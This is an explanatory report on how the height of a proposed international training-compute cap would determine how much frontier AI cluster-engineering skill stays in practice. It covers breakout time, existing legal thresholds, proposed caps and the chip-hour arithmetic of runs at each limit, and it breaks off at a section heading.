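# How the height of a training-compute cap determines how much frontier AI engineering stays in practice

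## What is a training-compute cap, and why would its height matter for engineers' skills?

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Researchers have proposed such a rule as the core of international agreements to slow or halt advanced AI development, reasoning that the most capable models have come from the largest training runs. One draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24 operations, while another proposal sets it at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

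The height of the cap determines which models nobody may build and what work AI engineers may keep practising. Under a high cap, they would do nearly the same work as before. Under a very low one, they would train small models on a few machines, and years might pass without anyone handling a frontier run, one about as large as the largest to date. How fast those engineers could return to frontier work affects how an agreement might end and how quickly someone could break it.

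### Training runs and how to count them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training adjusts these weights to improve the network's outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining but a great deal of human labour.

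A training run is one such process from start to finish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the term broadly, to include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also sets a second limit, a tenth of the main one, on further training of models that predate the agreement, to prevent large modifications to the strong models already in circulation.

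Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a run uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed and so indicates how much hardware is working at once. Training compute relates to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed, and "compute" alone can mean either quantity or the chips themselves. An H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a yardstick, delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years.

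Developers therefore join many chips into a cluster that works on one model. Each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the network, and the chips exchange results continually over fast links. Running a cluster takes its own set of skills. Engineers have to divide the work so that expensive chips do not sit idle, resume the run when hardware fails, and judge whether an instability in training will pass or ruin the run.

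The scale gap measures how far a cap lies below the frontier, and equals the compute of the largest frontier run divided by the cap. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP and took 100 days, and a cap then comes into force at 10^24 FLOP. The scale gap is 100. A team could use the whole frontier cluster and reach the cap in one day, which would give its engineers very brief practice with frontier hardware. It could instead use a cluster a hundredth as large for the full 100 days, which would give them long experience of a much smaller machine.

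A limit on FLOP/s, or on the number of chips that may work together, would rule out the first option. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can limit either total compute or processing speed. The choice is partly a matter of convenience for verification, but it matters a good deal for engineers' skills because some frontier problems come from the number of chips and others from the length of the run.

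### Caps and regulatory thresholds

Writers on AI governance use "threshold" to mean two things. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, applies the same phrase to a figure above which governments regulate AI. A cap stops work on runs above it by making them illegal, whereas a regulatory threshold lets that work continue but attaches duties such as registration or reporting.

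Some proposals set both a cap and a lower threshold for oversight. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example in which the US government halts new runs above 10^27 FLOP and requires companies to register runs above 10^25. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above their cap and monitor those between 10^22 FLOP and the cap.

Monitoring can still change what engineers learn from a legal run. In the band that Scher and colleagues describe, a developer must hand over all training code and give inspectors access to the data before the run starts. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Engineers may use only techniques from an approved list, and the authority agrees in advance to a set of small changes they may make during the run. People who work under such rules would stay familiar with mid-sized clusters, but they would have little room to improvise,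 and improvising when a run goes wrong is part of the skill. The draft also lets the authority permit larger runs for purposes it judges safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Two treaties with the same cap could therefore preserve quite different amounts of practice.

A compute cap is also an indirect way to limit what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they propose limiting the number of operations used in training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap below the usual size of frontier runs would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that remain legal. Engineers' skills would then decline unevenly. Under a low cap, people who design algorithms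 or prepare data could stay busy, while people who run very large clusters would lose that work. Scher and colleagues would also stop much of the algorithmic work through a separate research ban, which would erode skills whatever the height of the cap.

### What it means for skills to be current

Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents capture poorly and that people gain by doing a task or working beside someone who can do it. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) follows the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in defining it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

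Carrigan's example comes from Iran's uranium programme. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers worked this out by trial and error and fixed it with fabric gloves, after losing some centrifuges and, in Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work. So a missing piece of tacit knowledge can wreck equipment, but a competent team can recover that knowledge fairly fast. How long a team would need to recover everything it had forgotten about frontier training is an empirical question.

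For the purposes of a cap, an engineering team's skills are current if the team could take over frontier hardware and successfully run a frontier-size job without a long period of relearning. A run succeeds if it finishes and produces roughly the planned model at roughly the planned cost. The standard applies to teams because no single person runs such a job, and it requires more than general competence in machine learning. Whether a period of relearning is "long" depends on what it would delay. Timelines in treaty proposals are measured in months, so a few weeks is short and half a year is long.

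The claim under test is that a high cap keeps nearly all frontier practice in use, a low cap leaves engineers with a different kind of work, and skills stop being current at some height in between. The last part is the least certain. Methods might carry over from small runs so well that even a low cap would keep teams ready, or frontier work might be so specific to its scale that skills lapse under any cap that constrains it. The decline could also be gradual, with no single height marking the boundary. For example, cluster operations skills might go out of date at a tenfold scale gap, while model design skills survive a thousandfold one.

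### Two opposed aims

Breakout time is how long a party would need, after abandoning or violating an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. A longer breakout time gives other parties more chance to notice and respond.

Some people want frontier skills kept alive through a pause because they expect the pause to end. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI development are meant to end, and describes a compute limit that rises in steps once the parties meet agreed conditions. Engineers who had kept their skills could use each increase promptly, and would be less likely to make beginners' mistakes on the most powerful systems yet built. Finke also recommends that a party wishing to withdraw give four months' notice, which should let the signatories stay ahead of an outside state that has just acquired enough chips to match them. A team that needed a year to relearn its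 skills could make little use of those four months.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* made a related argument when GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the strongest model available. It argued that a pause would cut alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, off from the feedback they learn from, because they would have to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4. This argument concerns access to strong models, and it applies only partly to cluster engineering.

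The most important reason to keep skills is deterrence. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, longer than the six-month lag, because it slows as the follower has less left to copy. After two years of compliance, it takes only 5.74 months because both countries' stocks of chips have kept growing. In Gan's worked example, the agreement can hold as long as the time left to respond is at least 6.89 months. If the leader can restart at once, this condition is met until month 18.9.

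Relearning would use up some of that time. Suppose the leader's engineers need three months to get back into practice and the follower's do not. The follower's catch-up time must then stay above 9.89 months for the agreement to hold, but on Gan's figures it falls to 8.61 months by the end of the first year. Lost skills would therefore shorten the agreement from more than eighteen months to less than twelve. Gan's calibration is illustrative and uses assumed national payoffs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

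Other people want the skills to fade, because a violator would then have to relearn what it had forgotten before it could succeed. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation of designers learnt from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Building them again would partly resemble reinvention rather than copying. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. Ford, an analyst quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus's *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warned that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

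For AI, the loss of skills matters most under an agreement that leaves the chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement does this, and that a country that decided to violate it might therefore move quickly. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. With the chips still in place, a shortage of practised people is one of the few remaining sources of delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that AI systems able to automate AI research could make breakout times very short even with limited compute, in which case the loss of human skills would offer little protection.

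The two aims conflict most sharply over how the other parties would respond to a breakout. Let D be the months before they detect it, ℓ the months they need to restart their own programme, and T the months the violator needs to catch up. A restart comes in time if D + ℓ < T. If both sides have let their skills lapse and need r months to relearn, the condition becomes D + ℓ + r < T + r. The r cancels out, so the compliant side gains nothing from the lapse. But a government may instead respond with sanctions or action to disable the violator's data centres. If that takes s months and needs no AI engineers, the condition is D + s < T + r, and each month the violator spends relearning gives the compliant side another month to act. Letting skills fade therefore suits an agreement that relies on stopping the violator, but if the plan is to race the violator, it is better to keep them. Racing is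 least likely to work when the violator has practised in secret, because then only the compliant side has to relearn.

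## Where have limits been drawn, and how far below the frontier do they lie?

The laws that mention training compute only set regulatory thresholds for it. Caps exist only in proposals, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cap at the low end would force a frontier laboratory to shrink its largest training runs several hundredfold or more, while one at the high end would hardly affect them.

### Thresholds in law

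The EU AI Act sets the lowest statutory threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this carries "systemic risk", and the developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can change the threshold quickly by delegated act, which, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out, does not need the approval of the full Parliament.

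In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since passed laws that use the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

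Congress may override both. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a federal version of the California and New York framework that would permanently displace the states' laws. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers whose revenues and AI spending are both very large, so the size of a single training run would matter only indirectly.

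These thresholds do little to change what engineers practise, because frontier runs above all of them remain legal. They matter more because legislators already know them and might use them if they wrote a cap.

### Caps in proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify a compute limit, while the other four focus on verification and leave its value unspecified.

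The strictest limits are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models at 10^23. The second limit matters because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Chips can work faster if they store numbers less precisely, so a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation should count as only half a 16-bit one. To close this loophole, Scher and colleagues count operations both ways and use the higher total.

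The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the thresholds immediately if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. An engineering team could therefore spend months preparing a legal training run and find it forbidden before it started.

The next figure up, 10^25, is less clearly a strict cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as one and attribute it to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. In its discussion of pause thresholds, that paper gives 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that regulators have suggested. Exceeding it would trigger "higher scrutiny", which suggests a regulatory threshold. The paper says more about how to revise a limit than about where to start. It proposes that an expert panel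 adjust the figure whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute.

*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre both cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten classify both as licensing runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so engineers could keep working at that scale with a regulator's permission. Both also limit processing speed, to 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's proposal.

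### How large are frontier runs?

Measuring the scale gap requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which the companies that train the strongest closed models no longer publish. The largest published estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public evidence, is about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers have given no official figures for the closed models of 2026, but an estimate on an internet forum puts one of them near 1.3×10^27 FLOP. A forum post is weak evidence, but the number is plausible because 100,000 H100s could do that much computation in about 150 days.

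The table divides both values by each limit. For a cap, the result is the scale gap. For a threshold, it shows how far a frontier run exceeds the level at which duties begin.

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | Legal force | Gap if the largest run is 5×10^26 | Gap if the largest run is 1.3×10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Proposed monitoring threshold | 50,000 | 130,000 |
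| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Proposed cap on further training of existing models | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Proposed cap | 500 | 1,300 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Threshold, in force | 50 | 130 |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Proposed cap or threshold, depending on the reading | 50 | 130 |
| 10^25 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposed licensing thresholds | 50 | 130 |
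| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023 | Threshold, rescinded | 5 | 13 |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Threshold, in force | 5 | 13 |
| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Threshold, from January 2027 | 5 | 13 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposed caps | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The gaps in the table are more likely to be too small than too large, because Grok 4 is more than a year old and nobody outside the companies knows whether the forum estimate refers to the largest run of 2026. The exception is the gap for the 10^23 limit, which is too large. That limit applies only to post-training, so it should be compared with the post-training stage of a frontier model, which uses less compute than pretraining.

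On either estimate, a compute cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave present practice almost unchanged, though it would stop the next large increase in scale. If Grok 4 is the largest run, developers could double its size and stay within the cap. If the forum estimate is right, the company concerned would have to cut its run by about a quarter. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* could constrain developers much sooner, because a cluster held to 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

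The statutory figures would be strict limits if governments turned them into caps. A cap at California's 10^26 would limit new training runs to between 1/5 and 1/13 of frontier size, and a cap at the EU's 10^25 would limit them to between 1/50 and 1/130.

Scher and colleagues describe their cap as much closer to the frontier than a 500-fold gap implies. They call it slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP. They are measuring the distance in capability, and DeepSeek's engineers had come near the best models with less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch attributes to Grok 4. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore set back the quality of new models much less than the size of the clusters engineers use, and cluster size is what matters for cluster skills.

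The costs differ as well. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $500 million. A team that makes a mistake under the lower cap might waste a few hundred thousand dollars and could afford to try again.

### Why the authors chose these heights

MIRI has given the fullest explanation of any of these numbers, in a post about the draft treaty. It starts from the premise that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous system. The cap could therefore be set too low, which would deprive the world of useful AI for no reason, or too high, which could lead to a catastrophe.

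AI companies can forecast the results of large runs by training a series of small models and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, that relates compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then use the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model. MIRI gives two reasons why a treaty negotiator cannot use this method to determine where danger starts. First, loss alone is little indication of what a model can do in the world. Researchers would have to relate loss to test scores and then show that the tests reflect real abilities, which is notoriously hard. Second, a scaling law holds only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

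MIRI describes its thresholds as gambles. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a bet that nobody can train superintelligence with that much compute using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a bet that nobody can do it below that level even with methods discovered illegally after the agreement began, since runs that small would go unobserved. One reader replied that superintelligence might need as little as 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in little more than a day. If so, no authority could realistically enforce a cap low enough to prevent it.

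Because of this uncertainty, MIRI recommends a safety margin and places the cap well below current frontier models, even though it does not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It also urges caution because frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. Companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there is anecdotal evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the companies.

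Part of the margin would disappear before the treaty took effect. MIRI expects the treaty to take one to two years to come into force, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a 10^24 run when the treaty began would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 when MIRI chose the cap. MIRI believes the recent rate is faster. The cap could therefore allow new models as good as the DeepSeek models it was meant to sit below.

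The right margin also depends on the agreement's purpose. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew they were safe. Someone who fears mass unemployment might want a cap low enough that no new model surpasses existing ones, since even modest improvements could eliminate jobs. Aguirre's limit has a narrower purpose. He meant it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, with liability and licensing for systems below it, and it was higher than the compute of any existing model when he proposed it.

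Concern for ordinary users limits how low the monitoring threshold can be set. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident. Inspectors who examine runs in the monitored band above it would also learn whether algorithms were still improving despite the treaty's research ban. The draft thus makes some provision for keeping inspectors' knowledge current, but none for engineers'.

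Larger training runs are easier to detect, which favours a higher cap. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, but gives this little weight. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as more serious. They divide enforcement into watching declared sites, tracking newly made chips and finding undeclared sites, and conclude that as the threshold falls, finding undeclared sites becomes unworkable first. The other two tasks remain more workable because inspectors can monitor each known chip whatever the size of the forbidden run. So a cap chosen for safety may be lower than one chosen for enforceability.

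Politics has probably shaped these limits too. A reader of MIRI's post warned that negotiators would resist a limit of 10^24 because the EU and California do not regulate even models trained with several times that much compute. The reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, with little safety analysis. A co-author of the post broadly agreed and hoped it would supply some of the missing analysis.

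Neither Scher and colleagues nor MIRI give engineers' skills as a reason for their caps, and the published cases for the other caps do not depend on those skills either. Any effect of a cap of 10^24 or 10^27 on frontier practice would therefore be a side effect. Negotiators have some freedom in choosing the height of a cap. MIRI says that it is not tied to its thresholds, and if the compute level at which training becomes dangerous is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, several heights may be about equally defensible on safety grounds while preserving very different amounts of practice.

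### Does a higher limit shorten breakout time?

An essay published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between President Trump and President Xi, argues for low limits based on breakout time, meaning how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted AI to a gravely dangerous one. Its model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Negotiators of an AI pause would set the limit so that, by their estimate, breakout would take at least two to three years. The period is that long because the estimate could be badly wrong. If breakout actually took only one year, governments would still have time to react.

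The higher the limit, the less progress a violator still has to make to build a dangerous system. The essay adds that this progress would also be faster, because strong AI systems help researchers build stronger ones. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system would take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Uranium enrichment is different, because having half the material for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the rest. Even a limit that allows only harmless systems could therefore be too high, if a violator could get from there to a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

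The essay defines its limit by capability, and its argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a compute cap. A legal model gives a violator only a small head start in computation unless the cap is close to the compute needed for the forbidden model. Let F be that compute, C the cap, and R the speed of the violator's cluster. Training from scratch takes F/R, and starting from the best legal model would save at most C/R. If F is 10^27 FLOP and R is 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s), training from scratch takes 116 days. A legal model would save less than 12 days at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and less than three hours at a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

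The argument must therefore rest on how much permitted models help researchers and on the readiness of the people involved. A low cap on new training does little to reduce that help, because the strong models trained before the agreement would still exist. The essay acknowledges this and leans towards destroying the weights of the strongest recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Changing the number of chips would also change breakout time. The essay suggests that a pause with a stronger permitted model and a given number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and twice as many chips.

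The essay assumes a skilled team throughout. This is sensible for a cautious estimate, but it leaves out the time that a violator who had previously obeyed a low cap would need to relearn the work. Counting that time would strengthen the essay's case for low limits.

### Proposals without a FLOP figure

Some recent proposals restrict training without naming a number of operations. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", and two of them explained it in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run a finished model efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Some of these chips would have the weights of one approved model built into their circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian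 and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, add that governments would phase out the older, training-capable chips as the new ones arrived. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

The public could keep using approved models, and companies could build ever larger data centres to run them. Training would become rarer as the old chips disappeared. The English version of the article, published in Mint, proposes one exception for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

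For engineers, this pause would be very different from one under a compute cap. Those who run large inference clusters would keep some relevant skills, such as managing networks, power and failing hardware across many thousands of chips, but they would lose practice at keeping a single training run going on such a cluster. The size of the preserves would determine how many people kept that skill, and the authors give no figure for it. Lost hardware would also cause more delay than lost skill. When the pause ended, even a perfectly practised team would have to wait for new chips, as would a violator who had handed over the old ones.

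AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simpler and shorter measure in which the United States would, as a first step, forbid companies to improve their frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this would be to require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. While in force, the rule would work like a training-compute cap of zero for the companies it covered. AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. Frontier teams would keep their chips and might stop training only briefly, so the length of the stopgap would matter more to their skills than its severity.

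Negotiators could instead base a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, its loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would forbid models that score below an agreed value on an agreed set of texts.

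A limit on perplexity would automatically account for better algorithms. If a new method let developers reach the forbidden score with a tenth of the compute, the smaller run would be illegal too, whereas a compute cap would permit it until somebody lowered the cap. Scaling laws would help with enforcement, since they predict loss before a large run begins. But MIRI's objection to loss applies equally to perplexity, because neither directly measures what a model can do. Negotiators would also have to agree on the texts and scoring method, since a model's perplexity varies with both.

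A perplexity limit would let engineers use any number of chips, as long as the finished model did not predict text too well. This freedom would matter little in pretraining, because a developer has no commercial reason to use frontier amounts of compute on a deliberately mediocre model. It would matter more in post-training, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Unless the rules covered post-training separately, companies could keep running reinforcement learning on their largest clusters, and the engineers who do that work would stay in practice while their colleagues in pretraining did not.

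## What does a run at each limit look like on the machines?

A cap counts operations, but engineers work with a cluster of a certain size for a certain time. One formula connects the two:

compute in FLOP = chips × useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds

An H100 delivering 10^15 useful FLOP/s performs 3.6×10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 11.6 days on 1,000 chips. The table shows the same calculation for each limit from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

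| Limit (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2,780 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | 1.3 |
| 10^23 | 27,800 | 28 hours | 17 minutes | 13 |
| 10^24 | 278,000 | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours | 129 |
| 10^25 | 2.78 million | 116 days | 28 hours | 1,290 |
| 10^26 | 27.8 million | 3.2 years | 11.6 days | 12,900 |
| 10^27 | 278 million | 32 years | 116 days | 129,000 |

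Ninety days is a realistic length for a large run. According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, which are older and slower than H100s. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a 90-day run could use only 129 H100s, or about sixteen servers.

Epoch AI estimates that a training run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms. A nine-month run needs about 43 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 4,300 to reach 10^26.

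These figures depend on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. During training, a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained its largest Llama 3 model with 3.8×10^25 FLOP at 38 to 43% utilisation, or 380 to 430 trillion useful FLOP/s per H100. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, every run in the table takes two and a half times as long, so a 10^24 FLOP run takes 29 days on 1,000 chips. Lower utilisation therefore means that engineers spend more days at the machines under the same cap.

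The speed of a run also depends on its number format. Meta's figures are for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so 10^15 useful FLOP/s is a fair estimate of the speed of an 8-bit run at about half the peak. MIRI uses nearly the same value in calculating that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach its cap. Its draft treaty counts operations equally whatever their precision, so switching to 8-bit training would shorten a legal run but would not increase the number of operations allowed.

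### A cap on FLOP leaves the size of the cluster open

A FLOP cap limits only the product of chips and time, so a cluster of 100,000 chips can legally run for 2.8 hours under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 28 hours under 10^25 and 11.6 days under 10^26.

Idle chips don't use up the compute allowance, so engineers would spend longer at the machines than these times suggest. Meta has experience with clusters of about 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a cluster has a failure every 18 minutes and that restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes. A job that makes progress for only eight minutes in every 18 would need more than six hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and would fail about twenty times in that period.

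In those hours a team would practise starting a very large job. It would divide the model among the chips, open the network connections, load the data and check whether the arrangement kept the chips busy. It would also practise finding failed servers and restarting. But the run would end after roughly 500 training steps, because each step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's cluster. In a step, the model processes one batch of data and the software then adjusts the weights. In the Llama 3 run, Meta spent the first 8,000 steps raising the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, to its full value. At step 500 a model has barely begun to learn, and problems that take weeks to develop would not have appeared yet.

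A cap on each run does not limit the number of runs, so the team could start again the next day with fresh weights. Continuing with the previous day's weights would add to that day's total. At the price MIRI gives for 10^24 FLOP, each drill would cost about $1 million, which a large company could easily afford if it already had the chips for serving customers. A month of daily drills would also give its staff some practice at keeping the hardware working.

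Regulators could prevent this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to approve every run of this size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes another kind of FLOP cap, which limits an organisation's total operations over a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. Repeated drills would then all count towards the same total.

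A hardware cap directly limits the size of the cluster engineers can practise on. *A Narrow Path*, for example, proposes a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 10,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A cluster running at that limit takes 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and 116 days to reach 10^26. If the FLOP cap is high, engineers under this hardware cap can still practise running one job for months, but they cannot practise on 100,000 chips even for an hour. A low FLOP cap with no hardware cap lets them practise on 100,000 chips for a short time, but not run a large cluster on one job for months.

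The choice between a FLOP cap and a hardware cap also affects people who develop methods for large clusters. Barnett catalogued 36 techniques behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed nine of them with a negligible amount of FLOP. Many of these techniques produce the same mathematical result as an older method but use the hardware better, so a few passes through a model are enough to test them. One is ZeRO, which saves memory by spreading the data needed for training across many chips. Its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but hardly any total compute. A FLOP cap would barely affect such work, but Barnett's example hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which allows five H100s, would have ruled it out.

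### Splitting the model across chips

Engineers split a model across chips because it does not fit on one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form. The optimiser, the software that calculates how to adjust the weights, needs about six times as much memory as the weights themselves, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Together, the weights and optimiser fill 71 H100s, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

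Meta divided the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large matrix calculation. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and each passes its results to the next. In data parallelism, each group of chips gets its own share of the training data, and the groups combine their results after every step. For most of the run, Meta used eight-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. When it later trained the model on very long texts, it also split each text across 16 chips and reduced data parallelism to eight-way.

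A smaller run needs less splitting of the model across chips. Meta fitted a scaling law to small test models to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. Scaling down from the Llama 3 run with Meta's exponent gives a best size of about 70 billion weights at 10^24 FLOP. With its optimiser, a model of that size needs about 13 H100s, so it fits on two servers. At 10^22 FLOP the best size is about 8 billion weights, and two chips are enough. Engineers under a cap of 10^24 would still split models, but they would have little need for long pipelines. But sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each word, need more memory for the same compute, so training them would keep more of the skill in use.

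Adding chips also makes it harder to keep them all busy. Utilisation on Llama 3 fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384, because Meta kept the total batch the same and each group of chips received half as much data per step. The losses can be larger on much smaller clusters. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with a total of 480 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. When the team expanded from 16 servers to 60, throughput, presumably per chip, dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and engineers had to change how they divided the model to recover the lost throughput. A cap of 10^24 would leave clusters of this size in regular use.

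Long runs give engineers time to improve the layout. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, began two production runs on 9,600 chips with a simple version of its training code and kept replacing it as they ran. Wan and colleagues report that utilisation rose 1.25-fold over a three-month run and 1.58-fold over a one-month run of a sparse model. They also found that layouts chosen in small tests were often not the best at full scale. In a drill of a few hours, engineers could see that a layout was slow but would have little time to try another.

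### Network traffic

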